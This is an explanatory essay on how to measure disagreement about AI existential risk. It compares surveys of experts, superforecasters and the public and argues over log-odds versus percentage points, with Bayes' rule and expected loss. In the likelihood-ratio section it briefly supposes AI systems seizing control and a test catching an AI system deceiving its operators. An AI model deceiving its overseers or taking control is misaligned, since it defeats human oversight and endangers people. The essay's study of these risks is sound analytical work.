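# Disagreement about AI risk: log-odds, probability and what counts as convergence

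## How far apart the estimates are, and three ways to state the gap

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Estimates of its probability this century range from far below 0.1% to above 50%, and some people at both ends have thought about the question for years. Since 2022, researchers have brought such people together in forecasting tournaments and in joint projects between opponents, partly to see whether argument and evidence would narrow the gap between their estimates. Whether the gap narrowed depends on how one measures it, and the usual measures can give very different results.

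### What a p(doom) refers to

A person's estimate of this risk is called their p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures attributed to well-known people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is lowest at less than 0.01%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is at 10–25%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

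The estimates in that list are answers to different questions. To compare two p(doom)s, one has to know which outcome each person had in mind, by what date, and under what assumptions about how AI develops.

Estimates depend on which outcome is being estimated, and extinction is narrower than most of the alternatives. The question AI researchers have answered most often covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects AI systems to take control of the world but leave people alive would give that outcome a high probability and extinction alone a low one.

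A forecast's deadline is easily lost when the forecast is restated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) quoted the remark in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, six years too early.

The best recent figures on how assumptions affect the estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts who make forecasts every month. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP's organizers asked for the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI progress is slow and AI remains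 a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, progress by 2030 is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the expert medians for the slow scenario as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and for the rapid scenario as 1%, 5% and 10%.

The institute summarizes the effect of speed as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is about twelvefold. If the date and the speed both change, the median goes from 0.08% to 10%, a factor of 125, with the same panel and the same definition of catastrophe. Two people could therefore quote numbers that far apart without disagreeing.

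Some gaps remain after this kind of adjustment, though. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) gave 0.38%. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, so the gap doesn't come from superforecasters doubting that it will arrive. Dividing each median by 0.9 gives a rough idea of what the groups would say if they took powerful AI for granted, and the gap hardly changes, at 3.3% and 0.42%.

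### Who gives the estimates

The largest set of answers comes from AI researchers. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). Of these researchers, 1,321 answered the question about extinction or disempowerment quoted above, which named no date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports from the survey's data that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Other respondents saw different wordings. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the other. The mean was 14.4% for a version limited to the next 100 years.

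Those answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. Other large surveys give a sense of researchers' attitudes. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" On whether researchers are worried about existential risk, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) concludes that "our survey suggests not". But in a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, as *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November. These results are compatible, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5% may well name some nearer harm as the main worry and still think 5% is reason enough to slow down.

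People who work on AI safety give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median is five times the AI researchers' median on a similar outcome. Higher estimates are to be expected from this group, because people who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to make a career of working on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a still higher mean, 50.5%, among people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. They answered a lightly adapted version of the AI researchers' question before the event began.

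Superforecasters give low estimates of extinction risk from AI, but they consider a much smaller AI disaster likely. In the 2026 LEAP forecasts, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%. The two groups' disagreement about extinction therefore arises somewhere between a disaster of that size and extinction itself.

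The public is the hardest group to place, because pollsters usually offer people words rather than numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when the LEAP organizers asked members of the public for a number, the median for the 50-death event was only 35%. "Somewhat likely" in a poll probably doesn't translate into any particular probability, since taken literally these answers would mean that the public finds the destruction of humanity more likely than the 50-death event.

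Kauk asked 241 large language models the researchers' question and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the human researchers, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement probably reflects shared training data more than the size of the risk.

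### One gap, three sizes

A probability $p$ is a number between 0 and 1, or between 0% and 100%. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

$$\text{odds}(p) = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log-odds (0.69 with natural logarithms), whether the doubling starts from one in a million or from one in three. The tournament's 3% and 0.38% differ by a factor of about eight, a little under one order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

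Some respondents answer exactly 0%, which has no log-odds because zero has no logarithm. Kauk plots the estimates on a logarithmic scale of probability, which has the same problem, and draws every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of the axis.

Suppose Ada's estimate is 0.1% and Ben's is 25%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives these figures as the estimates of the "skeptics" and the "concerned" in an earlier study of the disagreement.

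Subtracting one probability from the other gives a gap of 24.9 percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 250, which is how Lohn states it. For the odds, Ada's 0.1% is 1 to 999 and Ben's 25% is 1 to 3, so Ben's odds are 999/3 = 333 times Ada's. It takes about 8.4 doublings to get from one to the other, and in natural log-odds the gap is

$$\ln\frac{1}{3} - \ln\frac{1}{999} = \ln 333 \approx 5.8$$

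The ratio of probabilities and the ratio of odds are close when both probabilities are small, but they can differ widely when the probabilities are large. Ada thinks the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99.9% and Ben thinks it is 75%. The ratio of those probabilities is only 1.33, although neither of them has changed their mind. The ratio of the odds is 333 whether we compare their estimates of catastrophe or of avoiding it. This is a good reason to prefer odds to plain ratios of probability, and it leaves two serious candidates, percentage points and log-odds.

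Suppose Ada and Ben argue for some months, and one of them changes their estimate. The table shows the gap at the start, the gap if Ada raises hers to 1%, and the gap if Ben instead lowers his to 15%.

| | Start: 0.1% and 25% | Ada moves: 1% and 25% | Ben moves: 0.1% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 24.9 points | 24.0 points | 14.9 points |
| Ratio of probabilities | 250 | 25 | 150 |
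| Ratio of odds | 333 | 33 | 176 |
| Doublings of the odds | 8.4 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Gap in natural log-odds | 5.8 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

Ada's move closes less than 4% of the gap in percentage points and would be hard to see on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%. The same move closes 40% of the gap in log-odds, and someone might call it large because Ada now thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely as before. Ben's move down by ten points closes 40% of the gap in probability but only 11% of the gap in log-odds. A referee who picks the scale after seeing who moved can therefore report substantial convergence or almost none.

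The log-odds scale can also give strange-looking results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yampolskiy at 99.9%, while Axios puts him at 99.99%. In odds, these are 999 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. That is another factor of ten, almost exactly as big a step as Ada's, though most readers would take the difference for a slip or rounding.

### Which gap should close

So if Ada ends at 1% and Ben is still at 25%, have they come closer together? There are four main answers.

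Some would measure the gap in log-odds. Under the rules of probability, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by the same factor wherever that person starts, so the log-odds gap shows how much evidence it would take to move Ada to Ben's position.

Others would state the gap in percentage points, because expected harm is proportional to probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) counts a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of extinction as more than eight million lives saved in expectation. The figure is the same whether the probability starts at 25% or 1%.

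Another approach is to compare what Ada and Ben would do. They count as agreeing about a precaution if both of their estimates are above, or both are below, the level at which each thinks it is worth taking. Survey respondents can report directly whether their estimate reaches their own threshold. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security experts, 61% judged the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe to be at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

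The last option is to distrust the numbers on any scale. Shendruk calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate of 10–20% is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Lohn would have experts rate the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately, since someone with good evidence on both sides and someone with almost none can both answer 25%.

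## The case for measuring the gap in log-odds

The case for log-odds rests on Bayes' rule, under which a gap in log-odds is an amount of evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let $H$ be the claim that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, $\neg H$ the claim that it does not, and $E$ some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability a person should assign to $H$ after learning $E$:

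$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The rule for $\neg H$ has the same denominator, so dividing one equation by the other gets rid of it:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on the site Read the Sequences. Someone rolls a die. A bell has a 20% chance of ringing if the die lands on 1, and a 10% chance otherwise. Before the roll, the odds of a 1 are 1 to 5. The bell rings, which is twice as likely with a 1 as without, so the odds become 2 to 5, or a probability of about 29%.

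In log-odds, Bayes' rule is a sum. Evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and the statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, calls the logarithm of that factor the weight of evidence. He states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Good learned this method from Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers in the Second World War kept running totals of the evidence for their guesses. Turing's unit was the ban, which multiplies the odds by ten. A deciban, a tenth of a ban, multiplies them by about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive. Doubling the odds takes about three decibans, or one bit.

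Arbital's *Bayes' rule* shows how separate pieces of evidence add up. Suppose either Andrew or Betty is coming to pick you up from the airport, and you think them equally likely. You find a blue car already waiting, and it honks. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to drive the blue car, but Betty is twice as likely to be there on time and four times as likely to honk. In bits in favor of Betty, these three observations count as −1, +1 and +2. The total is 2 bits, so the odds are 4 to 1 that Betty has come, a probability of 80%.

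Simple addition works here because the three observations are independent once you suppose that a particular person is driving. When pieces of evidence overlap, you have to work out how much each one adds to those you've already counted. Overlap is common in arguments about AI. For example, if two forecasters are worried because they read the same report, their worries don't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

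Good shows that, apart from the choice of unit, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only measure of evidence that meets a few modest conditions. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. A person's new probability should depend only on that weight and the old probability, and the weights of successive pieces of evidence should add.

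Good also objects to using differences in probability. An increase of 1/4 from a probability of 1/2 requires evidence of 3 to 1. The same increase from 3/4 would reach certainty, which no finite amount of evidence can do, and from 0.9 it would give 1.15, which isn't a possible probability.

### Why shared evidence leaves the gap alone

Suppose Ada is now at 0.12% and Ben is at 20%. Ada's odds are about 1 to 832 and Ben's are 1 to 4, so Ben's odds are 208 times Ada's. To reach Ben's odds, Ada would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 208, which is 7.7 doublings or about 23 decibans. That evidence could be one strong discovery or eight weaker ones, each a little less than twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

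Now suppose that both of them learn the same thing and agree on its likelihood ratio, $L$. Each multiplies their odds by $L$, so the gap between them in log-odds becomes

$$\log(L\times\text{odds}_{\text{Ben}})-\log(L\times\text{odds}_{\text{Ada}})=\log\text{odds}_{\text{Ben}}-\log\text{odds}_{\text{Ada}}$$

The $\log L$ terms cancel, and the gap is exactly what it was before. This holds for any evidence, however strong and whichever way it points, as long as they agree about what it shows. The probability gap behaves very differently:

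| Evidence both accept | Ada | Ben | Probability gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 against danger | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 points | 208 |
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points | 208 |
| 100 to 1 for danger | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85.4 points | 208 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 for danger | 99.92% | 99.9996% | 0.08 points | 208 |

If the evidence is 100 to 1 for danger, the gap between Ada's and Ben's probabilities more than quadruples, and they would appear to have become polarized. If it is 100 to 1 against, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a percentage point, and they would appear to have reached a consensus. In both cases they have read the same evidence in the same way, and their original disagreement remains. The ratio of their probabilities is also unstable, falling from 167 to 9 when the evidence points to danger.

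This matters for anyone who studies whether debate brings people together. After a year of alarming news about AI, a researcher who measures the gap in percentage points could conclude that discussion had driven two groups apart, when both had only read the news and given it equal weight. After a year of reassuring news, the same researcher could conclude that discussion had brought the groups together when it had no effect.

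A small final probability also doesn't show that someone has ignored the evidence. Arbital gives the example of an HIV blood test in a population where about 1 donor in 100,000 has the virus. A positive result is about 500 times as likely for a donor who has the virus as for one who doesn't. That is strong evidence, but the probability of infection after a positive result is still only about 0.5%. A skeptic who went from 1 in 100,000 to 0.5% would have moved further in log-odds than the distance between Ada and Ben.

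The last row of the table is a harder case for the log-odds view. After evidence of a million to 1, Ada and Ben are both above 99.9%, and almost anyone would say that their disagreement was over, yet the gap in log-odds is as large as ever. A defender can answer that the difference would show up again in their probabilities if equally strong evidence arrived on the other side. That is true, but the gap reflects what Ada and Ben believed before they saw the evidence, and with this much evidence those starting beliefs matter little in practice.

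### What does close a log-odds gap

If Ada and Ben assign different likelihood ratios to what they learn, $L_A$ and $L_B$, the gap changes by $\log L_B-\log L_A$. It shrinks if Ada, who started lower, finds the evidence for danger stronger than Ben does. The Forecasting Research Institute chose a logarithmic measure to estimate how much the answers to particular questions would shrink such a gap.

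The simplest way for the gap to narrow is for Ada to learn evidence that Ben already had. Suppose Ben once worked at an AI company and saw test results that are ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. His 20% already takes them into account, so hearing about them again doesn't change it. If he tells Ada, and she believes him and agrees about what the results show, her odds go up tenfold, which brings her probability to about 1.2%. The ratio of his odds to hers falls from 208 to 21.

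The gap can also close without new evidence, if someone changes their mind about what the old evidence shows. Suppose Ben's 20% rests partly on three warnings from experts, each of which he counted as 4 to 1 in favor of danger, for a total of 64 to 1. He then finds that all three experts were repeating one argument, so together they are worth only 4 to 1. His odds fall by a factor of 16, to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. He and Ada are now a factor of 13 apart. People often make this kind of correction in a good argument, when they find that they counted something twice or overlooked an innocent explanation for it.

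Agreeing on a likelihood ratio is harder than it sounds, because "AI causes a catastrophe" covers many different scenarios. Suppose that a catastrophe could happen either because AI systems seize control or because people misuse them. Tests then catch an AI system deceiving its operators. Ada and Ben agree that this result is ten times as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in a safe one, and just as likely in a world heading for misuse as in a safe one. But Ben thinks that a catastrophe, if one happens, has a 90% chance of being a takeover, so his overall likelihood ratio is $0.9\times10+0.1\times1=9.1$. Ada thinks it has a 90% chance of being misuse, so hers is 1.9. Although they agree on how likely the result is in each scenario, the ratio of their odds grows from 208 to about 1,000.

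The cancellation in the table is exact, but it depends on a strict condition, and real evidence will often widen or narrow the log-odds gap a little. The advantage over percentage points is that any change in the log-odds gap means Ada and Ben differed either in what they knew or in how they interpreted it, and either difference is worth finding out about.

### Counting progress in log-odds

Yudkowsky has also proposed log-odds as a unit for progress in reducing the risk. He did so on April Fools' Day 2022, in a post about facing likely extinction with dignity, and readers disagreed about how much of it was a joke. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, summarizes the serious part as the claim that humanity is very likely doomed, because AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly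 work. On this view, people should maximize the log-odds of survival, and should do so by thinking of the effort as dying with dignity. The reply accepts the pessimism and the unit for the sake of argument but objects to the mindset, which its author finds demotivating.

The best reason to use log-odds is that they let people with very different expectations agree about how useful a piece of work is. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 99% and an optimist puts it at 20%. Researchers then solve a problem that both consider important, and the pessimist's estimate falls to 98% and the optimist's to 10%. The pessimist's odds of catastrophe have fallen by a factor of 2.02 and the optimist's by a factor of 2.25, so they nearly agree about how much the research achieved, although they disagree about how high the risk was to begin with. If we compare probabilities instead, they seem to disagree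 about the research too, because the optimist's risk has halved while the pessimist's has hardly changed.

Similarly, learning the first digit of a lock's combination makes a random guess at the whole combination ten times as likely to succeed. Two people can agree on that even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

Some participants went further and argued that a given amount of research should buy roughly the same log-odds wherever one starts. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds a threshold $T$ that nobody knows. The quality has an expected value $m$ plus some luck, and the luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one and a spread of $s$. Then

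$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-T)/s}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\text{odds}(\text{success})=\frac{m-T}{s}$$

Work that raises $m$ by one unit adds $1/s$ to the log-odds of success. That amount does not depend on $T$, so a pessimist who thinks the threshold is distant and an optimist who thinks it is near will credit the work with the same gain in log-odds.

This elegant argument depends on the choice of curve. If luck follows a normal distribution instead, one standard deviation of extra quality multiplies the odds of success by about 17 for someone who thinks the threshold is three standard deviations away, but by only about 5 for someone who thinks it is one away. Nobody knows which curve describes alignment research, or whether "quality" is a single quantity.

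Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) develops a formal model from the same assumption, mainly to study how much people can do to bring about a very good future. If a unit of effort adds $\alpha$ to the log-odds of an outcome whose probability is $p$, the probability rises by about $\alpha p(1-p)$. This gain is largest at 50% and shrinks toward both ends. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a unit of effort changes the probability by 2.5 percentage points for someone at 50%, by 1.6 for Ben at 20%, by 0.1 for the pessimist at 99%, and by about a hundredth of a point for Ada. On this model, Ada and the pessimist both expect the work to change the probability very little, although they have opposite views of the danger.

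In the model, the expected gain also depends on how uncertain you are about the true chance, which a single probability doesn't show. Forethought compares two city councils, each with a 50% chance of passing a bill. On one, the members are undecided. On the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, though you don't know which way. Lobbying is more useful on the undecided council. This uncertainty lowers the expected gain from $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average estimate, to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ minus the variance. Someone who thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 99% has an estimate of 50%, but should expect about a twenty-fifth of the gain that a person who is sure the chance is 50% would expect.

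Forethought acknowledges that the size of $\alpha$ varies enormously between problems, and that successive units of effort on one problem may shift the log-odds by very different amounts. The assumption that each unit of effort shifts the log-odds by the same amount therefore needs a defense specific to AI risk, which nobody gave in the exchange over Yudkowsky's post.

A more basic objection is that maximizing log-odds can mean choosing a lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival. A second plan is equally likely to leave that chance at 0.1% or 1%, depending on something we will learn later. The second plan's overall chance is 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer it. But its average log-odds correspond to a probability of only about 0.32%, so someone who maximizes expected log-odds would choose the first plan. Under the second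 plan, the same person would give something up to avoid finding out whether the chance was 0.1% or 1%, because finding out lowers the expected log-odds.

Defenders of the proposal answered that log-odds are a guide for the short run. A gambler who expects many more bets should try to multiply the bankroll rather than stake everything on one slightly favorable bet. In the same way, people who think the chances are poor should look for steps that multiply them and remain able to take later opportunities. Paul Christiano, who is far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, gives similar advice in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks maximizing the log-odds of success is a more robust way to prepare for lucky breaks than assuming that alignment will turn out to be easy in some particular way and planning for that. People who feel doomed are tempted to make that assumption, but Christiano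 thinks they would probably pick the wrong way even if alignment did turn out to be easy.

That seems right as a rule of thumb, and the example of the two plans seems like a good reason not to treat log-odds as the final goal. But both points are compatible with using log-odds to measure a disagreement. A person can say that Ada and Ben are 7.7 doublings apart without thinking every doubling is equally valuable.

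### Very small numbers

On the log-odds scale, 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every other probability. Yudkowsky sees this as a virtue in his essay, and concludes that 0 and 1 shouldn't count as probabilities at all, since no evidence could change the mind of a person who really held one of them.

Log-odds have no lower bound, which is a nuisance for anyone analyzing a survey. A single answer of 0% makes a group's average log-odds minus infinity, and answers just above zero distort the average nearly as much. If ten skeptics all say 0.12% and one then changes the answer to 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, the group's average probability falls only to 0.108%. But its average log-odds fall to the equivalent of 0.03%, which raises the ratio between the group's odds and Ben's from 208 to about 840.

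The same person then reconsiders and says one in a million, which halves the ratio. A referee working from averages would report that the skeptics and Ben had come closer by a factor of two, even though nine of the ten skeptics hadn't moved and the tenth still thought the danger absurd. Anyone who combines forecasts by averaging log-odds has the same problem.

The usual remedy is to compare medians. Converting probabilities to log-odds doesn't change anyone's rank, so one extreme answer has little effect on the median, and even a 0% causes no problem unless half the group gives it. But a median misses a lot. If the four lowest skeptics in a group of ten all raised their estimates tenfold without passing the middle of the group, the median would stay the same.

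Another remedy is truncation, which raises every answer below some floor to that floor. The ratio between the group with the one-in-a-billion member and Ben is then about 270 with a floor of 0.01%, and about 340 with a floor of 0.001%. Both are much closer to 208 than 840 is, but the result depends on the floor, so a referee should choose it before seeing the answers.

Truncation replaces the probabilities people gave with ones they didn't give. Whether that is a fudge depends on whether they meant the original numbers. A reader of Arbital's page complained that the log-odds scale is dangerously misleading, because going from $10^{-100}$ to $10^{-99}$ matters much less than going from 1% to 10%. Another replied that a tenfold increase in probability means the same thing anywhere on the scale, and that people only have to remember where on the scale they are before making a final judgment.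 The reply is correct about evidence, provided that the person giving the number really has weighed evidence that finely.

To check whether someone means one in a billion, we can ask how evidence would change their answer. If they mean it, they should still say only one in a million after seeing evidence of 1,000 to 1 for danger, and only 0.1% after evidence of a million to 1. Probably few people who write down such a number would stay that low. If one alarming but ambiguous test result would take them to 2%, they were never at one in a billion, and "negligible" would have been a more accurate answer. A floor fairly represents what such people meant. Ada's 0.12% is above both floors tried here, so the problem with tiny numbers affects group averages much more than the comparison between her and Ben.

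## The case for measuring the gap in probability

Tiny estimates cause trouble on the log-odds scale but hardly register in percentage points. Someone who goes from one in a billion to one in a million has moved by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Even an answer of exactly 0% causes no problem when forecasts are averaged. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 3% to 6% of the forecasts were zero, depending on the cause of extinction. People who prefer to measure in probability think these differences should count for little, because they barely change the harm we should expect.

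### Expected loss

*Against the De Minimis Principle*, an article on whether some risks are too improbable to bother with, uses "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted outcome times its severity. If a catastrophe would do an amount of harm $L$, Ada expects a loss of $p_A L$ and Ben expects a loss of $p_B L$. Their disagreement about the expected harm is

$$p_B L - p_A L=(p_B-p_A)\,L$$

So the probability gap is the disagreement about expected harm, apart from the choice of unit. If the gap halves, so does the disagreement. The log-odds gap has no fixed relation to harm at all, and two pairs of people show how badly it can mislead. Two economists put the chance of human extinction at 0.0001% and 0.01%. Two engineers put it at 10% and 50%. With 8 billion people alive, the figures are:

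| | Economists | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 0.0001% and 0.01% | 10% and 50% |
| Gap in natural log-odds | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Probability gap | 0.0099 points | 40 points |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 and 800,000 | 800 million and 4 billion |
| Difference in expected deaths | about 0.8 million | 3.2 billion |

The economists are about twice as far apart as the engineers in log-odds. But the gap between the engineers in expected deaths is about 4,000 times the gap between the economists, so it would be odd to call the engineers' disagreement the smaller one.

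The example counts only people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations will use a much larger $L$, but the larger value multiplies both differences by the same factor, so the engineers' difference is still 4,000 times the economists'. The argument does, however, require the two people in each pair to agree about $L$. If both say 1%, and only one of them counts the people who would never be born, they expect very different amounts of harm, and comparing their probabilities will not show this.

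Intuition is a poor guide to the size of a change in risk. Keage and Loetscher (2018), in *Estimating everyday risk*, note that an extra percentage point of risk can feel large to someone who starts at 1% and trivial to someone who starts at 55%. For extinction, either step adds 80 million expected deaths. On the expected-loss view, the log-odds scale repeats the intuitive error, because it makes the step from 1% about 17 times as large as the step from 55%.

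Measuring the gap in probability still takes small risks into account. The economist with the lower estimate expects 8,000 deaths, which could justify some spending, whereas a *de minimis* principle would exclude the risk before anyone calculated the expected deaths. People who study forecasting also defend their work in terms of expected lives saved. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, argue that even modest gains in information, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, would save an enormous number of lives in expectation.

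### How well people judge very small probabilities

Measuring the economists' gap as 4.6 also assumes that 0.0001% and 0.01% mean different things to the people who said them. There is good reason to doubt this. A forecaster who often says 70% can check whether those events happen about 70% of the time, but nobody can check a forecast of one in a million that way.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 380 unrelated events a one-in-a-million chance, when the true chance of each is one in 100,000. The chance that none of them happens is 99.6%, compared with 99.96% if the forecaster were right. Seeing none happen is therefore almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio of 1.003. It would take about 300,000 such events to bring the chance that none happens down to 5%. Yet on the log-odds scale, this undetectable tenfold error is 2.3, slightly more than the whole gap between the engineers.

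Superforecasters earned their reputation on other kinds of questions. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, joins Lu and Mellers in replying to critics led by Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*. They say the tournaments used questions whose answers experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and they concede that nobody had tested whether those methods produce teams who can handle extreme risks.

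Surveys suggest that most people have no stable opinion about very small probabilities. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys in which separate samples of more than 200 people answered the same question about extinction. The median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other.

The 2022 tournament's organizers found an even larger swing within one sample of college graduates. When asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the graduates gave a median of 2%. In a follow-up, the organizers listed some reference points, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. That is a change of 2 percentage points, but 13.3 in log-odds, which is more than twice the distance between 0.1% and 25%.

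The format of the answer probably explains a little of this. Experiments in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceive a given risk as higher when they read it as "1 in x" than when they read it as a percentage. Someone trying to express the same level of worry would then give a lower probability in the "1 in x" format. But that effect was far too small to explain a factor of 600,000, most of which probably came from the list of rare events.

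People are much better at ranking risks. Keage and Loetscher asked 284 people to place 20 activities on a line from "very low risk of death" to "very high risk of death". The answers broadly followed the real order, but Keage and Loetscher concluded that people have a poor sense of how much riskier one activity is than another. The line may partly explain this, because it had no numbers and little room for the real range. Climbing Everest, for example, is 12,000 times as deadly as walking 27 miles. Still, the result gives little reason to trust people's sense of ratios between small risks.

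Most of these were members of the public, and professional forecasters are presumably harder to sway. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, treats it as an open question whether even top forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. People tend to ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks them about it, and then give it too much weight. Morris proposed checking skilled forecasters' answers for contradictions and testing the forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities.

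Careful reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty, because the reasoning might be wrong. Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) reproduces the abstract of *Probing the Improbable*, in which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raise this problem for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ is the claim that the expert's argument is sound, then

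$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

An expert's calculation usually supplies only $P(X\mid A)$, the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose both economists accept an argument that puts the risk at one in a million, but one of them also allows a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and thinks the risk would be 1% if it were. That possibility adds $0.01\times0.01$, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the risk the argument gives. This economist's estimate is therefore about 0.01%, and a modest doubt about one argument accounts for the entire disagreement. An advocate of log-odds could fairly answer that this doubt is worth discovering. But neither economist has much basis for choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%, and the log-odds gap depends heavily on that choice.

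The best evidence against measuring the gap in probability comes from Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They rounded 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics to coarser values and checked how much accuracy this lost. When they divided the scale into seven equal bins and replaced every forecast below about 14% with the middle of the bin, about 7%, the superforecasters' average error grew by 86%. The difference between their forecasts of 1% and 7% was clearly informative. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

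However, the same rounding of low forecasts slightly improved accuracy on the median question for the forecasters as a whole. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal bins, each about nine percentage points wide, and the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. To apply a logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues had to change every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, which affected 19% of the forecasts. So the study provides good evidence against rounding 1% up to 7%, but not about whether anyone can distinguish 0.01% from 0.0001%.

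### What a gap in percentage points can miss

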